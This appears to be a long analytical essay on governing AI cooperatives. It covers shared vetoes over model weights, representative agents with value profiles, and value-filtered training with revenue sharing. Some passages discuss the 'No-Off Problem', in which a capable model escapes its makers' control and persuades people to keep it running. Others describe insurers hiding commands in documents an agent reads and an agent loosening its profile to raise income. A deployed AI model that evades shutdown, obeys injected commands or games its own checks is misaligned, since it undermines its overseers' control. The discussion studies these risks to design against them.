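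They are unusually clear about where the scheme would fail. A good candidate has a definable group of people with a stake in it, does harm that is reversible and grows with the computing it uses, and produces results that others can check. They think an agent that allocates a city's electricity would suit it well, and rate a member-owned commercial cooperative as a medium fit. They rule out:

- military systems and any others whose actions can't be undone, because a market is the wrong way to decide on them
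- general-purpose consumer chatbots, which have no definable community and could do catastrophic harm that doesn't depend on how much computing they use
- personal assistants, which serve one person and so leave nothing to decide collectively
- trading agents that compete against other people, since there is no obvious group entitled to vote

The scheme therefore excludes the weapons systems that A would most want to stop. It would also handle B's complaint about insurance poorly, because Chandra and colleagues consider it unsuitable where harm is diffuse, delayed or disputed. The chips can prove which model ran and how much computing it used, but someone else has to judge whether the result was harmful. A budget also cannot restrict one purpose without restricting the others, so halving it would halve what the model could do for the clinics as well as for the insurer.

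### Telling one purpose from another

| Means | Who can stop a use | What they can detect | If someone gets a full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | the licensor, through a website or court | public breaches | the terms still apply, but private use is hard to see |
| Hosted access | the steward | requests and customers' identities | the steward can no longer stop that copy |
| Split weights | any member with a part nobody else has | that someone wants to run the model | the members lose their veto |
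| Protocol model | all the holders of one slice, acting together | whether a user has paid for access | that copy runs without the network |
| Proof of training | nobody, once training ends | broken training rules | the proofs remain valid |
| Compute licence | whoever holds the signing key | which model ran and how much computing it used | it runs on chips that need no licence |

Suppose a clinic and an insurer each send the model the same recording of a woman. The model performs the same computation and returns the same score for both. The requests differ in who sent them and what the sender does next, so a device that examined only the weights, the recording, the score and the computing used could not distinguish them. Better ways of splitting or encrypting the weights will not remove this limitation.

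Some purposes are easier to spot from the request itself, such as writing a threatening letter, at least if the sender is careless. The members can also restrict where the model runs. Chandra and colleagues expect hardware to be able to prove that an agent stayed within a closed environment and used only approved tools. A cooperative could use this to confine the voice model to hospitals' record systems, which would exclude many uses at once, but a hospital employee could still read a score off the screen and pass it to an insurer.

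The members can supply the missing information themselves. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which a program called a policy engine checks evidence, such as signatures or proof of identity or payment, and issues a pass if the evidence meets the rule. A separate program allows access to the model only with a pass. The cooperative could require A's signature for each new customer and purpose. A could then sign for a clinic and refuse the ministry, which a member cannot do if it can only switch everything off.

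This proposal comes closest to giving the members both powers, but the second depends on A's judgement of what the customer has told it. If the ministry falsely claims to be planning flood relief, A may sign, and the engine will accept the signature. Catching the lie takes an auditor who can visit the customer or an employee who reports it, and deterring it takes a contract with large enough penalties. Technical controls make these older methods more effective because they give the members something to withhold when they discover the truth.

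### A model that nobody can switch off

The more widely a network spreads its model, the harder the model may be to stop. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of training models this way. He works at Pluralis Research and favours the approach, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

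A few people can stop a model in a company's data centre by cutting the power. In a network of volunteers or investors, the model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all of its slices. To stop it, the participants would have to leave at nearly the same time, but a successful model would be earning them money and attracting newcomers. The gravest case Long describes is a highly capable model that has escaped its makers' control and persuades people to keep supplying it with machines.

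The number of copies of each slice strongly affects whether a model survives when machines leave. As a rough example, suppose a model has 20 slices and each machine independently has a 90% chance of leaving. If ten machines hold each slice, the chance that every slice survives is about 0.02%. With 100 machines per slice, it is over 99.9%, but the model would run much more slowly.

Long replies that outsiders might derail a dangerous training run by joining it and sending in bad updates, though this would work only if the network checks updates by occasional sampling. If it could easily check every update, he thinks physical disruption, such as cutting communications, might be the only option. He also argues that a shared network reduces other risks because its data and methods are public, its members have less reason to race one another, and nobody can take the weights and remove the safeguards.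 He concludes that the overall risk is lower than with today's companies.

The last of these points is the strongest, because a company that publishes its weights can't switch off the copies either. The rest of the comparison is less convincing, because openness about training helps people notice a problem but doesn't help them stop the model. Long and colleagues later conceded that their changing slices prevent anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown.

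The objection does not apply to every way of sharing control. When A, B and C each hold a third of the weights and nobody has a spare copy, the model cannot run without all three, so any one of them can switch it off. In a large network with many copies, the model stops only if every holder of some slice leaves, so a few members who want to continue a use can keep the model running. People describe both as models that nobody controls alone, but only the first protects a member who wants to refuse a use.

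Compute licences would also make stopping easier, since a model would halt when its licence expired unless people renewed it. But this would again give the power to whoever controls the signing key. Chandra and colleagues suggest dividing the key among representatives, so that several must agree before they can sign a licence. The cooperative would then have to decide how many. If all three members must sign, A can end the military use by declining, but this will also end the clinics' use unless each licence covers a single customer.

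## What it means to delegate a value judgement to an agent

If the cooperative needs A's signature for every new customer, someone at A has to read every request. A busy member may prefer to leave this to a *representative agent*, an AI agent that takes part in decisions in place of a person or organisation, its *principal*. The agent works from a *value profile*, a stored statement of what the principal accepts and rejects. The profile is *fixed* if the agent may not change it while acting for the principal.

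### Carrying out a rule, interpreting it and choosing it

Suppose B tells its agent to refuse insurance risk scoring. An insurer asks to score applicants, and the agent refuses. B has delegated only a task, because B itself decided the answer.

A company then asks to use the model to score people who want to join its "health club", which charges a monthly fee and pays its members' hospital bills. Somebody has to interpret B's rule to decide whether the club counts as insurance. This can be difficult, but anyone who knew why B made the rule would probably apply it to the club.

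Later the insurer makes a different request. It wants the model to use its existing customers' medical records, with names removed, to predict the cost of their hospital care next year so that the insurer can set aside enough money. The insurer would receive one total and no scores for individual customers.

B's rule does not cover this. B made the rule because it thinks insurers should not charge people more for an illness they did not choose. A forecast for the insurer's reserves does not single anyone out, but a high forecast might lead the insurer to raise everyone's premiums, or to stop selling insurance in a town where many people are ill. B has never considered whether either would be as bad as charging one sick person more. Whoever answers the insurer has to make a value judgement about what B's rule should be.

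Interpretation and value judgement overlap, since an interpreter often has to ask what a rule is for. A practical test is whether the reasons B has already given settle the case. They settle the health club case, but the forecast requires a value judgement because they leave it open.

B could give its agent a default, such as refusing anything that no rule permits. This makes the agent's answers more predictable, but the default is itself a value judgement about every use B hasn't thought of. If B didn't choose the default, the designer of the agent's software probably did.

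### Instructed and independent representatives

Political theorists have long argued about how much a human representative should decide. In 1774 the voters of Bristol elected Edmund Burke to Parliament. A colleague wanted voters to be able to bind their representatives with instructions, but Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He said that a representative should give great weight to voters' wishes but also owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. He also complained that instructions settle a question before anyone has discussed it.

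In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin examined the dispute over whether representatives should do what their principals tell them or what they judge best for their principals. She imagined standing in at a financial conference for Jones, who is bad with figures. If she did what Jones would do, she would despair at the numbers and probably choose badly, which is not what he sent her to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she concluded that both sides were right. Representatives have to use judgement in their principals' interest, but the principals' wishes must stay relevant, and the two should not be in lasting conflict.

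An agent with a fixed profile resembles an instructed representative. It pursues B's interests rather than the whole cooperative's, and relies on judgements that B made beforehand. The two differ when the instructions don't cover a question. A human representative could telephone B about the hospital forecast, but an agent that has to answer without asking will fall back on its default or on whatever its language model learned in training. In the second case it acts as an independent representative, as Burke did, but Bristol's voters had heard Burke speak before they elected him, while nobody chose the agent for its judgement.

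Voters can also punish a representative by removing him, but B's agent has no career to protect, so B has to control it mainly through the profile. This resembles what the political theorist Jane Mansbridge called *gyroscopic* representation, in which voters pick someone who already shares their commitments and leave that person to act on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge still expected such representatives to explain their decisions. Ideally, they and the voters would also ask each other whether they still agreed and whether their reasons had changed. B's agent can point to the line in its profile that led to a refusal, but the conversation is of little use if nobody can change the profile afterwards.

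### How to make a value profile

Yoon and Lim propose an AI cooperative that would use such profiles to filter its members' training updates. They do not specify whether a profile consists of written rules or comes from a person's choices, and they include no step for revising it.

B's board could write the rules itself, such as "Nobody may use the model to set an individual's insurance premium or to refuse an individual insurance." If the agent later refuses a customer, B can find the sentence that led to the refusal. The drawback is that someone has to anticipate the cases.

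B could instead compare pairs of proposed uses and choose the one it would rather permit. A program then gives each use a score $s$ that fits these choices. A common formula for the probability that B prefers use $a$ to use $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

If $a$ scores one point more than $b$, the formula gives about 73%. Once the program has learned how scores depend on a use's features, it can score uses that B never saw, including the hospital forecast. But it scores them by their resemblance to earlier examples and gives no reason that B could check. The comparisons also show only the order of B's preferences. B may prefer insurance scoring to military targeting and reject both, so someone still has to choose the score below which the agent refuses.

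A third method is to have a language model write the profile after reading an interview or a record of past decisions. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues tested this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), using people's ratings of chatbot answers, possibly offensive comments, moral questions and political opinions. One language model read some of a person's ratings and described the values behind them in ordinary text. A second model read the description and predicted how that person would rate other items.

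The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a person improved the predictions. The original ratings helped most. On the four large datasets, the written profiles preserved over 70% of the improvement from the ratings. Facts such as age and religion generally helped much less, except in a political survey, where they predicted answers better than the profiles did.

The profiles also affected predictions in sensible ways. Another language model, given two profiles and two sets of predictions, matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. For instance, it had to decide whether someone who valued individual liberty or someone who put the collective good first was more likely to approve of refusing a vaccine.

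This is a good result for a short text, but recovering 70% of the improvement doesn't mean that a profile captures 70% of a person's values. The original ratings were an incomplete guide to those values, and rating a comment is a much simpler decision than licensing a model to an insurer. Sorensen and colleagues left the question of whether people feel that their profiles represent them to future work.

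They also call inferred profiles guesses, because different values can produce the same ratings. Suppose B has refused every insurer so far. B may object to charging sick people more, to showing medical records to anyone outside a hospital, or to relying on a model that makes too many mistakes about individuals. These objections could lead to different answers on the hospital forecast, which uses medical records, sets no one's premium and may be accurate in total even if it is wrong about many individuals. A language model that has seen only the refusals has to guess which objection explains them, and may guess wrong.

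### Who wrote the profile

A profile written by hand usually has an identifiable author. If B's board adopted the rule against insurance scoring, the minutes will show who proposed it and who voted for it. B can ask those people what they meant, and the other members know whom to blame for a badly drafted rule.

An inferred profile may have no author in this sense. B's staff supplied the choices, a software company wrote the prompt and selected the language model, and the model produced the text. The profile might contain the sentence "B values commercial freedom" even though nobody at B ever thought it. The staff could fairly say they only answered questions, and the company could fairly say it only processed the answers.

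The wording of an agent's instructions greatly affects what it does. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models 12 descriptions of people with different political views and asked the models to answer a questionnaire as those people. Which description a model received, if any, explained about 88% of the variation in answers on economic issues and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose descriptions from across the political spectrum. Still, they suggest a steward who gives every member a ready-made profile to fill in could have more influence than the company that supplies the language model.

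B can become the author of an inferred profile by reading, correcting and adopting it. Sorensen and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which people draw general principles from their particular judgements and then revise whichever principles or judgements seem wrong. The process could help B discover what it thinks. But it takes effort, and a director who signs 20 pages unread has accepted responsibility for the profile without deciding what it contains. B cannot read a learned scoring program in the same way, so it would have to judge the program by its answers to test cases.

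### Would the group have decided the same?

Even if B writes the profile carefully, the agent may not represent B well. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting an agent as faithful if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached had the agent's principal taken part in person.

The agent therefore doesn't have to copy its principal's words. Jarrett and colleagues considered exact copying too strict a test, because many differences in wording have no effect on the decision. But checking each reply separately is too weak, because small errors can build up over a discussion. They measure an agent's departure from its principal by

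$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}[Q(\omega)],\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}[Q(\omega)]\Big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ describes how the members would behave if they all took part themselves, and $\tilde{\pi}$ how they behave when agents replace some or all of them. Under a decision procedure $\tau$, each leads to an outcome $\omega$ with some probability. $Q$ is the value of that outcome for each member, $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two averages. $\mathcal{L}$ is zero when using agents doesn't change the average value.

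Suppose A and C both want to permit the hospital forecast. Under majority voting, it is permitted however B's agent votes, so even a badly mistaken agent would look faithful. If any member can veto the use, the agent's vote decides the outcome. The formula therefore takes the largest difference over a range of procedures, so that an agent cannot count as faithful just because its vote did not matter under one of them.

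Now suppose B opposes the forecast before the meeting, each member has a veto, and B's profile tells its agent to refuse. During the discussion, C describes an insurer that set aside too little money, went bankrupt and left patients with unpaid bills. B would have changed its mind and voted yes if it had been there, but the agent votes no and blocks the forecast. The agent followed B's instructions exactly, but it fails the test because the outcome would have been different if B had taken part.

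This failure may be avoidable, because C's story gave B new facts without changing what B cares about. If the profile had recorded that B wants to protect sick people from losing their cover, instead of just telling the agent to refuse forecasts, the agent could have taken the bankruptcy into account. A fixed profile can therefore let an agent respond to evidence, if it records B's reasons as well as B's verdicts.

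The criterion has a further problem when B's values change. Suppose a patient persuades B that it is fair for a whole town to share the cost of treating its sick residents. B now values the outcome differently than it did that morning. Jarrett and colleagues assume that each participant has one set of preferences, without specifying when they hold. Their formula therefore does not settle whether the agent should act on the values B had when writing the profile or the values B would have had after the meeting. In their case study, participants saw only a draft statement from an AI mediator, not one another's opinions, so they had less opportunity to persuade each other than a cooperative's members would.

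If an agent predicts how its principal, B, would have responded to an argument, nobody can check the prediction, because B wasn't there. An agent free to claim that B "would have been persuaded" could justify almost any vote. B also may not want its agent to reproduce every change of mind. B's director might have given in because it was late or because A threatened to leave, and the criterion would then count the agent as unfaithful for holding firm.

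This is Pitkin's objection to imitating Jones, and it seems right. What B would have done is useful evidence about what its agent should do, but B may reasonably want its agent to do better. Jarrett and colleagues developed the criterion for simulating group decisions and do not advocate replacing human accountability with agents.

### The case for fixing the profile

A fixed profile makes an agent more predictable. B can try the agent on a few hundred past requests before giving it any authority, and A and C can find out which customers B will refuse before spending months negotiating with them. The agent may still answer differently if a customer rewords the request. It may also do so if the software company replaces the language model, so B would have to fix the model version too.

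A stronger argument for a fixed profile is that it helps the agent resist pressure. An insurer that wants access can send B's agent hundreds of messages, perhaps written by an agent of its own, and needs only one of them to work. If B's agent could revise its profile during these exchanges, the insurer would have a reason to keep arguing. Fixing the profile prevents such revisions, much as a company might forbid its sales staff to change the terms of a contract on the telephone.

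The insurer can still try to persuade the agent that risk scoring is really "care planning", which the rule permits, or hide commands in a document that it asks the agent to read. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that instructions in a prompt cannot reliably prevent such attacks once an agent has access to powerful tools, and that a separate system should limit what the agent may do. B could do this with ordinary software that blocks any contract with a registered insurer until a person approves it.

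A fixed profile also makes the agent's work easier to audit, since an auditor can compare every decision with the same text. This is a weaker reason for fixing the profile, because B could change it often and still keep a dated copy of each version.

These arguments mostly support stopping the *agent* from changing its profile. B is less exposed to a flood of messages than its agent, and its board can take a week to consider a proposed change. Preventing B from revising the profile as well would make B more predictable to the other members, but would disadvantage B much more than restricting only the agent.

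### The case against fixing it

Nobody can write a profile that covers every use of a general model. The hospital forecast is a mild example of this because it resembles a use B has considered. A request to generate artificial patient records for training an insurer's staff would be further from anything in B's rules.

Principals also change their minds outside meetings. B may elect a new board, hear from its patients or see what happened after it permitted an earlier use. If its agent keeps applying the old profile, the cooperative will count a vote as B's even though nobody at B still holds the view behind it.

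A mistake in a profile can also affect many more decisions than one person's mistake. A committee that misreads a rule may hear a complaint after doing so once, while an agent can apply the same misreading to every similar request that day. Even with an error rate of 1%, an agent may be wrong about every health club that applies if its errors all concern health clubs. If one company's software generated the profiles for A, B and C, all three agents could make the same mistake, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the decision was right.

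### Expiry, referral and revision

B could set an expiry date, after which the agent has no authority until B renews it. Ibrahim and Li include time limits among six forms of delegation for AI agents, along with limits on what an agent may reach, conditions on when it may act and a requirement that several people approve. They focus on access to things like files, where an agent might lose permission to open a folder after an hour, but a value profile could last for months. If B's agent handles 40 requests a month, a mistake in the profile could affect up to 480 decisions before a yearly expiry date forces a review, or up to 120 before a quarterly one does.

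The main advantage of an expiry date is that it works even if nobody has noticed a problem. However, the date is unrelated to when problems arise, and a busy board may renew the profile without reading it. The cooperative must also decide what happens if B misses the deadline. Treating B's silence as a refusal could hold up every customer, while treating it as consent would remove the protection B wanted.

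The agent could instead refer unclear cases back to B. This suits the hospital forecast well, because B would make the value judgement and the agent would handle only the cases that B's rules settle. However, the agent must be able to recognise which cases are unclear. Work by Sorensen and colleagues suggests that this is possible. Their prediction models were well calibrated, meaning that answers to which a model gave a 90% chance were right about 90% of the time. B could ask its agent to refer any case where the agent's confidence is below 90%. But the finding concerned new ratings on familiar kinds of question, and a model may give a high probability to a wrong answer about an unfamiliar kind of use. It would help if the agent also referred any purpose that is not on a list B has approved.

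Referrals take up B's time, so an agent that refers half its cases saves B little work. An insurer might also write vague requests on purpose so that they reach a tired official instead of a strict agent. B can reduce this risk by letting the agent reject incomplete applications.

Finally, B could be free to revise the profile at any time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents interview people and then debate on their behalf. Users can edit what the agent remembers about them and the opinions it has submitted, and the site recalculates the group's position after an edit. A weekly email shows each user an action that the agent may have got wrong. Yet of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one.

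Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents. A hospital with money and patients' trust at stake would also probably check its agent more often than someone trying out a website. But the figure is a reason not to rely on revision alone, because a principal who isn't watching an agent gains little from the right to correct it. The site's corrections were also incomplete, since a change to an agent's memory affected its later contributions but not those it had already made in other debates.

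Low and colleagues point out that their site gave no way to tell whether a user was correcting the agent's mistake or had changed their mind. A cooperative would need to know which had happened before deciding whether to reopen a decision. If B's agent misread the profile when it approved an insurer, B has a good case for reopening the decision, since B never agreed to it. If B approved the insurer and later regretted it, the insurer and the other members have relied on a real decision, and B may have to wait until the permission comes up for renewal.

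Referral is the most important of the three remedies for value judgements, because it involves B before the agent commits B to anything. Revision lets B correct the mistakes it notices, and an expiry date forces B to look for the rest. B can adopt all three without letting the agent change its own profile, though B should probably require two officials to approve each revision, so that an insurer cannot bypass the agent by persuading just one official.

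## How a fully delegated AI cooperative filters training and shares revenue

An agent can also apply a value profile during training, before anyone asks to use the model. Yoon and Lim propose a *fully delegated* AI cooperative, in which each member gives an agent its data and a fixed value profile and leaves the training to the agent. The agent withholds whatever the profile rejects, and the cooperative pays each member according to how much its remaining contribution improves the model. Yoon and Lim present this as a framework and report no experiments.

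### From data to payment

Training starts once the members have handed over their data and profiles. At step $t$ the model has weights $\theta_t$, and member $i$'s data yield a gradient $g_{i,t}$. A *value filter* $F$ removes from this gradient whatever the member's profile $v_i$ rejects:

$$\tilde g_{i,t} = F(g_{i,t}, v_i)$$

The cooperative then adds up the filtered gradients and moves the weights by a step of size $\eta$:

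$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i \tilde g_{i,t}$$

To score a member, the cooperative asks how much the model would have improved if that member alone had moved it. It measures improvement by the *validation loss* $L$, the model's error on test examples that it did not train on. In its simplest form, the contribution score is

$$c_{i,t} = L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_t - \eta\, \tilde g_{i,t})$$

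A positive score means that the member's filtered gradient reduces the error. The cooperative adds up each member's scores over the whole of training to get $C_i = \sum_t c_{i,t}$. When it has revenue $R$ to share, member $i$ receives

$$R_i = R\,\frac{C_i}{\sum_j C_j}$$

where the sum runs over all the members.

### Why the scheme uses traversal learning

Yoon and Lim would run these steps on *traversal learning*, a way of training on separate datasets almost as if they were one. *Traversal Learning Coordination for Lossless and Efficient Distributed Learning* (Batbaatar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinating program, the *orchestrator*, that gets a count of each member's records and draws up batches that mix records from several members. Each member runs the model on its own records and sends back some intermediate results, which the orchestrator uses to calculate a gradient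 for the whole batch.

Federated learning, which averages separate updates, works less well when the members' data differ. In a simulation by Batbaatar and colleagues with 20 participants and critical-care records, a model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 88.0% of the time with traversal learning, 84.1% with federated learning and 88.3% with pooled data.

Yoon and Lim also argue that traversal learning makes it easier to work out each member's contribution because it preserves each gradient's path through the members, but this advantage is less clear. The original method averages the members' gradients before changing the weights, so the orchestrator would have to store and process them separately to filter and score them. It could do this, but a federated server also receives each member's update separately. Traversal learning may still allow finer scores, since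 the orchestrator can score a single batch rather than a long stretch of local training, but nobody has tested whether those scores are fairer.

The filter also undermines the main reason for choosing the method. *TL++* (Batbaatar and Yoon, 2026), a later version, aims to produce exactly the gradient that training on pooled data would give. When a value filter removes something, the cooperative deliberately uses a different gradient, so it can't assume the model will be as accurate as in the paper's tests.

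### One step with two weights

Suppose the cooperative's model has only two weights. Raising $x$ helps it diagnose patients, and raising $y$ helps it score applicants for insurance, which B opposes. Both weights start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the validation loss is

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\right]$$

The loss is therefore 1 at the start and would be 0 if both weights were 1.

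A's data give the gradient (−1, 0). The negative number means that raising $x$ reduces the loss, so A's gradient alone would move the model to (0.5, 0). The loss would fall to 0.625, which gives A a score of 0.375. B's gradient is (−1, −1) and would move the model to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25, so B scores 0.75. C's gradient is (0, −1), and C scores 0.375.

B's filter then removes the second number from B's gradient. C doesn't object to insurance scoring that treats demographic groups fairly, so suppose C's filter leaves C's gradient unchanged.

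| Member | Gradient | Score | Share of revenue | Filtered gradient | New score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | 0.375 | 25% | (−1, 0) | 0.375 | 33.3% |
| B | (−1, −1) | 0.75 | 50% | (−1, 0) | 0.375 | 33.3% |
| C | (0, −1) | 0.375 | 25% | (0, −1) | 0.375 | 33.3% |

The filter does what B asked, and B earns nothing for improving insurance scoring. But the three filtered gradients add up to (−2, −1). Because C's gradient includes the direction that B refused, the joint update still moves the model that way, to (1, 0.5).

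Without B's filter, the model would have reached (1, 1) in this step. If C's data keep pulling $y$ towards 1 in the same way, the remaining distance will halve with each step, so $y$ will be 0.75 after two steps and about 0.97 after five. B's refusal therefore delays the model's ability to score applicants by a few steps.

The example also makes the filter look more effective by reserving one weight for insurance scoring. In an actual network, the same weights may serve both clinics and insurers. Even if all three members refused to raise $y$, an insurer might find the diagnostic ability in $x$ useful enough for scoring. The filter controls only what B contributes to the model, not what the shared model can do or how anyone uses it.

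### Stricter values mean lower pay

If the cooperative has £90,000 to share, B's objection reduces B's payment from £45,000 to £30,000. A and C each gain £7,500 without doing anything differently. Members who know this have a reason to write permissive profiles.

The filtered scores also add up to more than the joint improvement, because A and B each get full credit for improving $x$. The scores total 1.125, but the joint update reduces the loss by only 0.875. A common remedy is to use each member's *Shapley value*, the average improvement it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. The members' Shapley values always add up to the joint improvement.

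The remedy, more accurate accounting, makes B's position worse. Whichever of A and B joins first adds 0.375 and the other adds 0.125, so each averages 0.25. C always adds 0.375, because nobody else now supplies $y$. C, which trained the model for insurance, therefore gets the largest share of the revenue, about 43%, while A and B get about 29% each. Without the filter, B's share under the Shapley value would have been 50%.

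Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, defend a similar penalty for privacy. In their scheme, each party adds random noise to a summary of its data before sharing it. More noise gives more privacy but makes the summary less informative, so the scheme gives the party a lower reward on average. They argue that parties will accept less privacy only if promised a higher reward, and that without a penalty some would demand far more privacy than they need, making everyone worse off.

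Part of this argument also applies to values. B supplies less than before, and A and C could fairly object to paying for training they never received. But Sim and colleagues want to discourage excessive privacy, whereas the cooperative invited B to act on its values. If the payments push B to abandon its objection, the filter has failed at its main purpose.

Reimbursing members' costs would reduce the pressure. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) propose paying each participant exactly what it costs to supply its data, and prove that participants then can't gain by gaming the system. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes hybrid schemes that combine a fixed payment with one that depends on contribution.

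The best repair is probably to reimburse the members' costs first and then divide the rest by contribution. If each member spent £20,000, the cooperative would have £30,000 left to divide. Under the original scores, the filter would then cost B £5,000 instead of £15,000. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues would not cover this arrangement, because part of the payment would again depend on the scores.

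### Who chooses the test

B's filter loses it money only because the validation test counts insurance scoring as an improvement. If the test covered only diagnosis, the loss would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$. A and B would then each earn half the revenue, with or without B's filter, and C would earn nothing. Whoever chooses the test can therefore decide how much money B loses by following its principles and whether C is paid.

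Members may struggle to agree on a test even when they have no moral dispute. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) gives the example of two hospitals that pool data to predict diabetes. Their patients differ, and each hospital would like the test to resemble its own, so agreement may be "tedious or even impossible". C would presumably also want separate results for each demographic group, because an average error can hide differences between groups.

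In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test examples for a simple classifier and recalculated the Shapley values of its training examples. The values moved towards zero and fewer were positive, although the training examples had not changed. A cooperative that blurs its test records to protect patients might therefore change what its members earn. Shen and colleagues largely corrected the distortion, but only by comparing the scores with those from the clean test, which the cooperative may not be allowed to use. They scored individual records, so the effect on a hospital's score might be smaller.

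Some methods are simpler because they use no test and instead measure how much a member's data change the model. But *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that members can raise some of these scores by submitting the same records several times. A test that members know in advance is also easy to exploit, since they can discard records that don't resemble it.

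Their solution is to set aside part of every member's data and score each member only on the others' portions. They tested this with three members, setting aside 25% of each member's data and having one member try tricks such as mislabelling records or submitting three copies of everything. On average, that member earned the most when it submitted its true data. When a member's own portion counted towards its score, it could raise its pay by making the rest of its data predict that portion well.

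This is the best available protection against cheating, but the cooperative would need to change its settlement formula to use it. The proof that members do best by being honest covers only Bayesian statistical models and assumes that the other members are honest. It also fails if the cooperative scales a member's reward by a number that depends on what that member submitted. The current formula does this, because the total it divides by includes the member's own score. Sim and colleagues would fix the scale beforehand. For instance, the cooperative could announce a price for each unit of contribution before training begins, though it would then need a reserve in case revenue fell short.

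Scoring members on one another's data wouldn't resolve B's objection. Suppose A's portion tests only $x$, C's tests only $y$, and B's tests both. If the cooperative adds up each member's scores on the other two portions, it gets the same numbers as in the table, so B still loses a third of its pay.

The members could address this by testing only the uses they have already agreed to permit. If they have ruled out insurance scoring, B loses nothing by refusing to train for it. This seems the fairest rule, but the members must then settle their disagreement over permitted uses before training starts, which the filter might have seemed to let them avoid.

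### Agents that check their own work

B's agent decides whether B's gradient complies with B's profile. A and C can't easily check, because the gradient comes from private records. If the agent misses a violation, B contributes to insurance scoring without knowing it. B would also be paid more for the mistake, since a weaker filter usually means a higher score. An agent told to maximise B's income would therefore have a reason to read the profile loosely.

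B's agent may also be unable to apply the filter by itself. In Batbaatar and Yoon's version of traversal learning, a member runs only the lower layers of the network. The orchestrator runs the upper layers and calculates their gradients, so B's agent sees only part of how B's data change the model. The orchestrator would need B's profile to filter the rest, and B would have to trust the orchestrator. Batbaatar and Yoon assume that every participant follows the protocol and do not claim to protect against one that deliberately breaks it.

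The best fix is to require a zero-knowledge proof that each update meets an agreed condition, as in the system by George and colleagues. A computer must be able to check the condition. This is easy in the two-weight example, because B's agent only has to prove that the second number in its update is zero. A rule such as "Do not help insurers" is much harder to express as a calculation.

B could adapt a condition they used for models that learn a series of tasks, which limits how much an update may worsen performance on earlier tasks. B could reverse it and require that its update not make the model better at a set of insurance cases. Someone independent would have to choose those cases, since an agent could otherwise pick ones that its update doesn't affect.

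Enforcing even a simple condition on updates can make the final model much more accurate. George and colleagues simulated 100 participants training a model to recognise digits. In two of the 100 rounds, a fifth of the participants submitted a model that always answered "0". The final model was right 49.4% of the time when the server rejected updates that failed an accuracy condition, and 33.1% when it accepted everything. But those attacks were crude, and the experiment checked the condition directly without using the proofs. An agent that leaves a little insurance training in an otherwise useful update would be much harder to catch.

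The proofs would also need adapting to traversal learning. When the orchestrator applies part of the filter, B needs proofs from both the orchestrator and B's own agent.

### When a contribution is negative

A member's updates can make the model worse on the test. For example, C's patients may be unlike everyone else's, so that training on their data increases the model's error on other people. If this happens often enough, C's total score will be negative, and the settlement formula can then give absurd results.

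Suppose A has a total score of 4 and B has 3, and the cooperative has £90,000 to share.

| C's total score | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | £60,000 | £45,000 | −£15,000 |
| −7 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| −10 | −£120,000 | −£90,000 | £300,000 |

With a score of −1, C owes the others money. At −7 the scores add up to zero, so the formula divides by zero. At −10 the total is negative, so A and B have to pay and C collects more than the cooperative earned.

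The simplest fix is to count a negative total as zero. This is a mild form of the threshold schemes in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, which pay only members whose contribution exceeds a set level. In all three cases, A would then receive about £51,400, B about £38,600 and C nothing. If no member has a positive total, the cooperative needs another rule, such as sharing the money in proportion to costs.

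The cooperative should make this correction at settlement, not after each step. Suppose a member alternately improves the model by 1 and worsens it by 1. After ten steps its net contribution is zero, but it would have a total of 5 if every negative score counted as zero. However, if the correction comes only at settlement, a member already far below zero can make the model worse without reducing its share any further. The cooperative could suspend such a member's updates while someone investigates. It should check the test as well as the member, since a negative score may only mean that the test leaves out the patients C knows best.

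### The insurer still needs an answer

Suppose the cooperative adopts all these repairs and an insurer asks to use the model. B gets no credit for training it rejects and, if the filter works, B's data did not push the model towards insurance scoring. This is valuable to a member that only wants to keep its own work out of a use. But the filter, the scores and the settlement all concern training, so none of them determines whether the insurer may have access.

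If the cooperative pools all its income, B will receive a third of the insurer's fee even though it opposes the insurer's use of the model. The cooperative could keep a separate account for each customer and let members decline their share, but if B declined, A and C would earn more from the insurer.

The members still have to approve or reject the insurer by a vote, a veto or some other rule. B's agent could apply the same profile here, but it would be judging a customer's request instead of a gradient, and A and C could outvote it under majority rule.

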